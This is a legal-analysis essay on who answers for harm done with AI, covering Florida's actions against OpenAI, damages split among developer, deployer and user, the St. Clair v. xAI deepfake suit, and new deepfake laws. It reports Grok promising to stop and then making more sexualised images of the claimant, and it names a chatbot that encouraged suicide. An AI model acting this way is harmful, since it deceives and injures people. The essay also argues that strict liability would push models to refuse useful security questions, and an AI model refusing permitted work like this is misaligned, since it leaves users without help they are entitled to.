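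Warnings to AI companies about misuse are becoming more common. On 3 December 2026, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health teams. The letters create no legal duty, but a company that ignored them would find it harder to tell a later jury that it had never considered the danger.

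### Florida and OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to penalize companies whose AI chatbots contribute to crimes. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five others at Florida State University. Prosecutors who reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, found that he had asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Uthmeier says Ikner also asked which gun and ammunition to use.

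Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it. His office demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting possible crimes to police, along with charts showing who held senior posts.

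Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the mental element. A person who told Ikner when the student union was busiest would be guilty of murder only if they knew what he was planning and meant to help. Someone could ask that question for an innocent reason, such as organising a cake sale. Ikner's other questions make the conversation far more alarming, but a prosecutor would still need to identify a person who understood it. If no employee read the chats before the shooting, it is hard to see who at OpenAI could have intended to help. Investigators seem to recognise this problem. FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that they are asking what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and what they intended by certain designs.

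Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, reaches the same conclusion about existing law but wants to change it. She suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and gives answers that plainly help. She admits it is unclear whom a court would then punish. Punishing the company would mean convicting it for a state of mind that none of its people had. A better-grounded charge would be that managers knew the system often gave such answers and recklessly did nothing about it.

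Uthmeier has also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In late September he asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI said in April that it would keep prioritizing safety while balancing privacy and other civil liberties.

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a new crime for companies. It could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including a business with practical control over the system's training or safety settings. Courts could fine the company, order it to pay victims, place it under outside monitoring or suspend its business in Florida. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* says legislators will not consider the proposal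 before March unless the state calls a special session. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), his office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove.

If legislators left out a fault requirement and courts did not presume one, a company could be guilty whenever a criminal found its chatbot's answers useful, however good its safeguards were. A university that distributed a free model might be guilty too. The surest way to comply would be to refuse many harmless questions.

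The Justice Department has taken nearly the opposite position. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse. He added that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He was speaking about cryptocurrency, but he also said that the law is "technology neutral". His speech does not bind Florida's prosecutors, who enforce state law, and a later administration could change the federal policy.

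Uthmeier has a point about incentives. If guilt depends on what employees knew, a company that never reviews dangerous conversations is safer from prosecution than one that reviews them and makes a mistake. Even the doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply to a company that simply never built a review system. Galeotti's position does not remove this incentive.

A legislature could require large providers to have trained staff review the most serious threats within a fixed time, and fine those that do not, without making companies guilty of their users' murders. Courts could fairly enforce a duty this specific without proof of fault, especially if the law allowed a due-diligence defence. Suspending a service that millions of people use lawfully is a much heavier penalty, so prosecutors seeking it should have to prove at least that senior managers were reckless. Many victims will care more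 about compensation, which they can seek through negligence and product liability claims without proving that the company wanted anyone to commit a crime.

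## How are damages divided among developer, deployer and user?

Imagine a seventh user, Grace, who holds a grudge against a former employer. She uses a coding agent to break into the controls of his cold store and switch off the refrigeration, which spoils $1,000,000 worth of frozen food. The employer can sue Grace, the deployer that sold her the agent and the developer that built its model, because a civil court can hold each liable for its own conduct and several defendants can owe damages for the same loss.

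### What each one answers for

Grace is the easiest to sue because she destroyed someone's property on purpose. If she had done it carelessly, she would owe the same compensation, but she could more easily cancel the debt through bankruptcy. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), a doctor without malpractice insurance owed about $355,000 to a patient who had lost a leg after his substandard treatment. The US Supreme Court let him cancel the debt in bankruptcy because he had not intended the injury. Ordinary bankruptcy normally does not cancel a debt for deliberate damage. Carol, who was reckless, could therefore probably cancel her debt to the clinic, while Anna probably could not cancel hers. American courts can also add punitive damages against someone who acted maliciously, so civil law does grade users by fault to some extent.

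The deployer must take reasonable care in setting up and running the service. It decides which systems the agent can reach and whether anybody reads the alerts. If Grace's account had triggered four alerts about attacks on industrial controls and nobody had opened them, a jury could well find the deployer careless.

Sometimes the deployer is at fault but the developer is not. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a developer's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. A misdiagnosed patient could sue the university, but he doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness.

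The developer's duty of care covers training, testing and release. It also covers security, since someone who steals a model can misuse it as easily as a customer can. In Grace's case, the developer might have known for months that a simple trick got past its anti-hacking filter and not fixed it.

People disagree about how far this duty should extend. Some people in the industry think the developer of a general model should owe nothing for other people's misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that indefensible, but he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty, as they have for ordinary goods. For example, American courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid licence.

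Liability also depends on the kind of loss, because many American courts refuse negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial. The cold store's owner lost property, but a clinic that lost only bookings might recover nothing from a careless developer or a careless user like David. Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax this rule when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

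### Defective products

The owner could also claim that the model was a defective product. Lawyers usually call this strict liability, but he would still have to prove a defect. For a design defect, most American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible or whether the product's dangers outweighed its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. In the cold store case, the safer design would be the same model with a repaired filter.

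Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. The refusal let the claims proceed without deciding them, so *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) overstates the ruling when it says the court cleanly resolved the question as a design defect.

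When an AI has plainly malfunctioned, as when a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. His proposal would help the cold store's owner less, because a coding agent that does what Grace asks has not obviously malfunctioned. The owner would still have to show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped her.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain of causation

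The developer will argue that Grace, not the developer, caused the loss. Courts once readily accepted this argument when the last person in the chain had acted deliberately. They are now more likely to ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery, and the decorator had to pay because theft is what a locked door is meant to prevent. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The cinema's owners were not liable because they had not known of earlier attempts to start fires there, and nothing about the building made arson especially likely.

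The closest precedent for a chatbot is probably *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Liam Youens paid an internet information broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then went there and shot her dead. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. But the broker sold a specific fact about a specific person, whereas a model that explains how refrigeration controls work is more like a textbook. If Grace named the cold store and said what she meant to do to it, her request would be much closer to Youens's.

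Manufacturers of defective products can also be liable when someone uses them to do violence. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer at a Nevada casino was wearing an oversized caricature head of President George Bush when someone pushed him, and the head's weight injured his neck. The maker said it could not have foreseen an assault. The Nevada Supreme Court left that question to a jury, because people might well shove a man dressed as a politician, and a harness might have protected him. Similarly, Grace's developer only needed to foresee that some users would attack industrial controls, not that Grace in particular would.

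That is easy to foresee, though, and so is almost every other misuse of a general-purpose tool, so developers would be liable for nearly all misuse if foreseeability were the only test. The owner must therefore also show that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard and that the omission made a difference. If Grace could have found the same method with a search engine in five minutes, the omission may have made no difference.

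### Should a careful developer pay for misuse?

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence is too weak a rule for the most advanced AI systems. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can do everything its competitors do and still expose the public to great danger. Strict liability would make the developer pay for any harm that still results, which would give it a reason to invent new safeguards or delay a release. Weil is most concerned about catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. He would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned out far worse, and require developers to carry insurance.

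Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of strict liability would cover far too much misuse. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal spreads malicious software to many more computers. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages in both cases simply for having built something useful.

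More fundamentally, he argues that under strict liability the developer would pay for all the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose each answer to a certain kind of security question is worth $3 to the user who asks it and $7 to strangers whose software becomes safer. One answer in 10,000 helps a criminal do $50,000 of damage, an average of $5 per answer. The answers do twice as much good as harm, but the developer can charge at most $3 for an answer that will cost it $5 on average, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model keep answering as long as a court would consider that reasonable.

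Weil replies that the government should subsidise the wider benefits, as Shavell proposes for other risky activities. Ramakrishnan persuasively answers that a grant to the company would not change the model's behaviour, because the company could take the money and still save $2 each time the model refused. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would remove the incentive to refuse, and officials could hardly price each one.

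His argument is less persuasive against a narrower rule that covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. He says judges would struggle to draw a line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find them in simple code. He adds that defenders may come to need the same hacking tools as attackers. That is a serious problem for hacking, but much less so for pathogens, because few strangers benefit from a public chatbot that will help anyone design one. A legislature could name pathogen design in a statute so that judges would not have to decide what is abnormally dangerous.

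### Who pays when the user can't?

A jury decides that Grace was 70% responsible for the cold store's loss, the deployer 10% and the developer 20%. Grace has only $50,000. How much the owner receives depends on whether each defendant owes only its own share ("several" liability) or can be made to pay for the whole loss ("joint and several" liability).

| | Share of the $1,000,000 | Each pays only its share | Solvent parties cover the whole |
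|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | $700,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Deployer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $316,667 |
| Developer | $200,000 | $200,000 | $633,333 |
| **Owner receives** | | **$350,000** | **$1,000,000** |

The last column assumes that the two companies split Grace's unpaid $650,000 in proportion to their fault. The owner could instead collect all $950,000 from one company, which would then have to seek part of it from the other.

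English law generally follows the last column. Some American states have abolished joint and several liability, and others keep it only for defendants above a certain share of the fault, such as half in Texas and 60% in Pennsylvania. A developer with a 20% share would normally pay $200,000 in either state. The American Law Institute recommends an exception that would matter here, under which someone who fails to protect a victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share.

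If each party paid only its share, the developer would pay less for failing to stop a malicious user than for failing to stop a careless one. If Grace had merely been careless, the jury might have put the developer's share at 40%, or $400,000. Her malice increased her own share and so halved the developer's, although guarding against malice was the developer's job. That is a reason to make the developer pay more than three times its share, even though this may seem unfair when Grace did the damage on purpose.

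A better objection is that joint and several liability encourages lawyers to look for a rich defendant with a small share of the blame. A developer that was 1% at fault could pay almost all the damages. Legislatures can prevent this by exempting defendants whose fault was slight, without adopting a threshold as high as 50% of the fault.

Joint and several liability lets courts grade users' fault and still see that victims are paid. If Grace had been reckless instead of malicious, prosecutors could have brought a lesser charge and the jury might have given her a smaller share, but the owner would still have received $1,000,000. A legislature therefore does not need to punish David as severely as Anna, or convict Emma at all, to compensate the clinic. Grace's wrong was in fact deliberate, so the $650,000 she would owe the companies that had paid on her behalf would probably survive bankruptcy.

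### Insurance and compensation funds

Joint liability works only if at least one solvent party is at fault. If the deployer and the developer had both taken reasonable care, the owner would receive only Grace's $50,000.

Compulsory insurance for users would help, but ordinary liability policies exclude deliberate damage. The law would have to make the insurer pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the user, as British motor insurers generally must when a driver deliberately injures someone. If the user had such a policy for $250,000, the owner would receive $300,000.

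A compensation fund could pay the other $700,000. A levy of $1 a year on ten million paid AI accounts would cover 14 losses of that size, before administrative costs. A fund could also pay when nobody can identify the user, or when the user was as careful as Emma. But a flat levy would give nobody a reason to be more careful.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. If another former employee had cut the cold store's power cable with an axe, the store's owner would have lost just as much but received nothing from the fund. A special fund is easier to justify if AI companies pay for it, since they profit from the tools involved. He also warns that developers of general-purpose models may find insurance hard to buy, because nobody can foresee all the ways these models could be misused.

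### St. Clair v. xAI

When users are anonymous, a victim may have nobody to sue except the company. On 15 January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualised fake images made by its chatbot, Grok, her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg announced. St. Clair is a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. According to Newsday, one of the images was an altered photograph of her at 14. Users of the social network X had requested the images, but she sued xAI rather than them. The ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that other deepfake victims are also turning to AI companies.

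Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* that New York law requires her to show that an unsafe design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The design does not have to be the only cause, so the users' part in the injury does not defeat her claim. xAI is also much closer to the harm than Grace's developer was, because its chatbot made the images and posted them publicly.

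St. Clair says that when she complained to Grok, it replied that it would stop, then produced many more images. If so, xAI had a warning that named the victim. Grok's reply does not prove that any employee knew about the complaint, but a jury could ask why xAI had no system for acting on such complaints.

xAI may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Baldocchi assumes that it protects companies that offer generative AI. That is doubtful, because the protection covers information from "another" provider, and the statute counts anyone who helps create the information as a provider. Tran notes that AI companies have avoided testing the point in court, since they could lose.

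The two sides have mostly argued over which court should hear the case. xAI moved it to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue there. A New York judge ordered the case transferred to Texas, and in July refused to delay the transfer while she challenged it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI was still pursuing its own suit in August.

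The location could affect how much she receives. In New York injury cases, jurors generally disregard the fault of anyone the claimant could not bring to court despite a diligent search. Texas lets a defendant blame an unknown criminal, and a defendant with half the fault or less usually pays only its own share. If Texas law governed the case, xAI could ask a jury to put most of the blame on people who can't be found.

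A similar dispute had the opposite outcome in California, where a federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action against xAI or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Four people are suing under pseudonyms. One alleges that her father used Grok to make abusive images of her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Another California class action tests the liability of a developer further removed from the misuse. The claimants' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser have added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that it released models without adequate safeguards and that other companies built "nudify" apps on them.

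xAI has also tried to pass its losses to a user. It sued Terry Harwood, who faces criminal charges over images of child abuse made with Grok, and relied on a clause in its terms that requires users to cover the company's costs. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so it is unclear what he would have to pay for.

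A company that has compensated the victims of a deliberate wrongdoer can reasonably demand repayment from him, although it can recover no more than he owns. But xAI's clause covers any claim "in any way related to" a person's use of the service. Read literally, it would make a user as careful as Emma pay for the company's own mistakes.

### Two bills and a directive

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. PolicyRisk lists new cosponsors from March 2026, but the bill was still in committee that June, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force of its own. The European Union's revised Product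 Liability Directive is already law, and it applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt matching national rules.

| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the user liable? | After substantially modifying or intentionally misusing the AI system | When their conduct helped a defective model cause harm | National law decides |
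| Does misuse excuse the developer of a defective model? | Not if it was reasonably foreseeable | Usually not, and weak safeguards can help prove the defect | Not if the defect also contributed |
| Who covers a user who can't pay? | Unclear | Other liable parties, though the wording leaves some doubt | The manufacturer |

Under the AI LEAD Act, anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes is a deployer, so Grace would be one. She would be liable as if she were the developer, because she intentionally misused the agent and the misuse caused the loss. The Act requires only the misuse to be intentional, so David might be liable for the whole failure even though he never thought about causing one, because he knew he had no permission to test the clinic's page. Emma would not be liable in this way, because she used her agent as its developer intended.

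In an odd exception, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Read literally, this exception could make Emma pay for a defect in a foreign company's model. No equivalent rule makes a developer cover an insolvent user. When both contributed to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording combines two opposite rules, and a court that stressed the word "portion" would leave the cold store's owner with $350,000. If the owner is a company, it may not be able to sue, since the bill gives private claims only to individuals.

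The Future of Life Institute puts more of the burden on developers. A developer that blames someone else's changes to its model must prove that the changes caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen them. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download might therefore remain liable after someone else removes the safeguards. A developer could not use terms of service like xAI's to make a user cover its losses, but it could still claim a contribution based on the user's part in the harm. The claimant must first prove that the model was defective, so developers would not be strictly liable for every misuse.

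The EU Directive comes closest to guaranteeing full payment. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer cannot pay less because a third party also contributed to the damage. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence. But only individuals can claim, so the clinic and the cold store would get nothing. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. National law still governs users' own liability, so member states can grade users' fault while victims collect from the manufacturer.

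### Bills to protect developers

Other proposals would give developers more protection. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended to Congress that states not be allowed to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. The recommendation does not change the law by itself. Proskauer (2026) explains that such a rule would break the chain of liability between the developer and the user. If the rule protected Grace's developer and the others paid only their own shares, the cold store's owner would receive $150,000.

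As Tran argues, it is hard to separate bad design from bad users when both contribute to an output. A state law that requires a chatbot to have a crisis procedure clearly regulates design. If a state required developers to keep adapting their safeguards to the ways people misuse a model, developers could complain that the state was punishing them for their users' conduct.

The RISE Act, a Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, is narrower. Under certain conditions, it would protect developers from liability when a professional such as a doctor makes an error while using AI at work. This protection is easier to defend because doctors usually carry insurance and can check a result before acting on it.

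Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Such harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill stalled in May 2026, when the state Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

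Under the bill, a careless developer could owe $1,000,000 for a cold store full of spoiled food but nothing for a billion-dollar disaster, when users and deployers would be least able to pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, is a better model for a legislature worried that one verdict could destroy a company. It limits what reactor operators owe, but also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool for victims, which now has billions of dollars in commitments.

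## What do the new AI laws ask of individual users?

Legislators have passed several AI laws that apply to individual users, most of them about fake sexual images. None creates a new offence for a failure like the clinic's, so Anna, Ben, Carol and David would still face charges under the older computer-crime statutes.

| Law | Conduct | Mental element | Required harm | Maximum penalty | In force |
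|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, adults | Publishing a realistic intimate fake online without consent | Knowing publication | Actual harm, or intent to cause it | 2 years | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, minors | Publishing a realistic intimate fake online | Knowing publication, with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse | None | 3 years | May 2025 |
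| UK image offences | Creating or requesting a realistic intimate fake of an adult without consent | Intent to create or request it, without a reasonable belief in consent | None | 6 months | February 2026 |
| UK image-generator offence | Making, possessing or supplying a tool made for child abuse images | Holders and suppliers must prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect | None | 5 years | Not by late August 2026 |
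| Italian deepfake offence | Spreading deceptive AI images, video or voices without consent | Intent, including as to the harm | "Unjust" harm to a person | 5 years | October 2025 |
| Italian aggravating factor | Using AI to commit any crime, in certain circumstances | That of the crime, and at least negligence about the circumstances | Depends on the crime | Up to a third more | October 2025 |
| Texas AI act | Developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Intent | None | Civil penalty of $200,000 per violation | January 2026 |

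### One fake picture in three countries

Suppose an eighth user, Henry, uses an image generator to make a realistic nude picture of a colleague without her consent and keeps it on his phone.

In England and Wales he is already guilty under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Prosecutors must prove that he made the picture intentionally, that she did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she did. They do not have to prove that he meant to hurt her or that she found out. Carelessly assuming she wouldn't mind is no defence, so negligence about consent is enough. He does have a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse.

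The separate offence of requesting such a picture applies even if nobody makes it, but Parliament defined a request as one directed to a person or made available to people. A user who publicly asks Grok on X to undress a stranger is probably guilty, because other people can read the request. If a chatbot refuses a private prompt, prosecutors could argue that the user directed the request to the company, which is legally a person, but a court might not accept this if the user expected no human to read it. Prosecutors could not charge the user with attempting to create the picture instead, because the general law of attempts does not cover offences that only magistrates can try.

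Henry would not yet have broken the American law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to publish these fakes or threaten to publish them, but not to make them. If he posts the picture in an online group, expecting his colleague to laugh, and she is humiliated, he is guilty, because the Act covers publication that "causes harm" as well as publication intended to cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. If the post harms nobody, prosecutors must prove that he intended harm.

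The Act does not specify what Henry must have known about his colleague's consent. For genuine intimate pictures, it requires only that the publisher reasonably should have known that the person expected privacy. For fakes, a court would probably apply the presumption from *Elonis* and require proof that Henry knew she had not agreed, since consent separates innocent from wrongful conduct here. The Act also exempts pictures of adults that are a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that this exemption follows free-speech law, which generally protects such speech more than speech about private matters.

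Oddly, a careless joke that humiliates an 18-year-old is a crime under the Act, but the same joke about a 17-year-old is a crime only if the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor or to arouse someone. Other federal laws, with much longer sentences, cover many sexual images of children.

The deepfake offence in Italy's Law 132, published in September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), covers cloned voices and fake political speeches as well as sexual images, but prosecutors have more to prove about the user. The fake must be capable of deceiving people, and publishing it must cause "unjust" harm. The criminal lawyer Lorenzo Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that this harm need not be financial but the offender must have intended it. Italian courts can find intent where a person foresaw a result and accepted it. Henry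 is therefore guilty if he realised his colleague would be humiliated and posted the picture anyway, but not if he honestly thought she would laugh.

This requirement may not last for sexual images. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish sexual fakes that are merely likely to cause serious harm, and Picotti thinks Italy may have to amend its law to comply.

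Italy's rule follows the offender's fault most closely, but it gives little help to a victim whose tormentor says he was only joking. The UK Parliament addressed this problem by grading the offence of sharing. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes that the Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime in England and Wales to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Someone who shares one without a reasonable belief in consent faces up to six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if they meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or did it for sexual gratification. Henry's claim that he was joking would reduce his sentence, but he would still be guilty of an offence.

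### A tool that is illegal to own

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. An ordinary image generator should fall outside this definition even though someone could misuse it, but a copy that someone has retrained to create such images would fall within it.

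A person accused of possessing such a tool must prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person knew. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a collection of image models, one of which has a harmless name but was retrained on abuse images. He would have to prove his ignorance, and could face up to five years in prison if he failed. In the case of Harold Staples and his altered rifle, prosecutors had the burden of proving knowledge.

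An English court might soften this rule. In a 2001 drugs case, most of the judges in the House of Lords thought a similar clause should require the accused only to raise some evidence of ignorance. Prosecutors would then have to disprove that ignorance. This would be fairer here too, because it is hard for people to prove they never suspected something.

Kingsley Napley said the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would take effect on 29 June 2026, but in late August the official text still listed this offence as not in force. Making the images themselves has been a crime for decades. The Act also contains an offence of supplying tools for making fake nude images, which is aimed at suppliers rather than users like Henry.

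### Intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits people from developing or deploying an AI system with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but an unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

Texas's AI act defines a deployer as anyone who deploys an AI system for use in the state, including individuals. Someone who sets up a chatbot to talk strangers into violence could therefore be liable, but someone who merely asks a chatbot a question probably could not. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the person 60 days to correct the violation. The penalties are civil and don't include prison.

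One of its clauses shows that a fault requirement can be too demanding. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing certain illegal sexual images. Someone who sells a program for making them could argue that he also intended to make money. A court might reject that argument, but a legislature can avoid it by leaving out the word "sole".

### Old offences and AI

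A government can enforce existing laws more vigorously instead of creating a new offence. President Trump took this approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud "against anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It also covers people who use AI during a break-in to further another crime. Someone who swindles people with a cloned voice but never breaks into a computer falls outside this priority, although they may well be guilty of wire fraud. The instruction is ongoing and has no due date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

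Existing offences work well when AI is a new way of committing a familiar crime. A lie told to get someone's money is fraud whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Panattoni suggests that courts should interpret existing offences to cover new conduct where the wording allows, which would avoid creating a separate crime for every use of AI. But if courts read a statute too broadly, they will convict people who had no fair warning that their conduct was a crime.

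Two American cases show the limits of this approach. In January 2024 Dazhon Darien, the athletic director of a Maryland high school, used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread quickly, and the principal received threats. In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant concedes that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disrupting school activities, an offence that requires wilful conduct and protects the orderly running of schools. It hardly describes what he did to the principal, and Italy's new offence would have fitted much better.

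In the other case, a jury acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant, on every count in June 2025. Kramer had paid a magician $150 to imitate Joe Biden's voice with AI, then sent the recording in phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters before the state's 2024 primary. It suggested that they save their votes for November. Prosecutors charged him with impersonating a candidate and with voter suppression, which required proof that he had knowingly tried to deter people from voting. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. Before the acquittal, the Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million for disguising the source of the calls.

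James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed women with real and AI-generated nude images. He admitted publishing digital forgeries, the Act's new offence, as well as cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. Cyberstalking requires intent to harass, intimidate or injure and normally carries up to five years in prison, while producing the obscene images carries up to 20. The new offence therefore added little to the sentence he faced. It matters more for someone like Henry, who posts one picture and is not guilty of stalking.

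### Should using AI raise the sentence?

Under Italy's Law 132, a court can increase the sentence for any crime by up to a third if the offender's use of AI was an "insidious means", made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend themselves, or made the consequences worse. The original bill applied this increase to any crime committed with AI, but legislators narrowed it. For deceiving voters and for two crimes of market manipulation, using AI is enough by itself to increase the sentence.

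Using AI probably does not make an offender more blameworthy. Suppose one swindler spends three months learning to imitate a pensioner's daughter, and another uses AI to clone the daughter's voice in a minute. Both mean to frighten the pensioner into handing over her savings, and if anything the first has shown more determination.

Judges already take the amount of harm into account, including the extra harm that AI often makes possible. Picotti points to the speed and reach of these crimes, which can affect countless people before they realise what is happening. If the second swindler takes $500 from each of 200 pensioners, a judge who gives him three years for stealing $100,000 has already counted the scale that AI made possible. Adding another year because AI made the consequences worse would punish him twice for the same losses. In April 2025 an English court sentenced Brandon Tyler to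 five years for posting sexual deepfakes of about 20 women he knew, and it didn't need a special rule about AI to reflect how many women he had hurt.

Sophistication raises the same problem. Deception is already part of the definition of fraud, so calling AI an "insidious means" of fraud may add nothing. American sentencing guidelines for fraud already increase the recommended sentence for larger losses, more victims and sophisticated means, which leaves less for an AI increase to cover. Picotti notes that Italy already had aggravating factors for hindering a victim's defence and for making the damage worse. He thinks the new factor would replace these rather than add to them, because a specific rule displaces a general one. That would prevent some double counting, but a judge who has already chosen a long sentence because of the losses could still count them again through the AI factor.

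The increase also does less to distinguish worse offenders from others as AI becomes more common. Picotti observes that traders routinely and lawfully use AI, so nearly every case of market manipulation would qualify for the increase. The crime itself still requires the same mental element as before, but under Italy's general rules, the increase can also apply to people who were negligently unaware of the aggravating circumstance.

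One of Italy's intended increases lowers the maximum penalty. Law 132 set a range of two to seven years for manipulating financial markets with AI, but legislators apparently overlooked an earlier law that had raised the range for the ordinary offence to two to twelve years. Picotti concludes that the seven-year maximum must now apply to the ordinary offence too.

The best argument for an increase is that misusing AI may cause a harm that the ordinary offence does not cover. Panattoni suggests that the public has an interest in being able to trust its dealings with generative AI. If cloned voices become common, people may hang up on relatives who really are in trouble. This harm is real, but it is hard to say how much of it any one offender caused, and a human impressionist who defrauds pensioners by phone also causes some of it.

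Longer sentences for using AI might also be justified because it makes crimes easier and more tempting, though they are a weak deterrent. A better rule would increase the sentence for conduct that makes the crime worse, such as impersonating a relative or targeting hundreds of people, whether or not the offender used AI.

### Is any of this strict liability?

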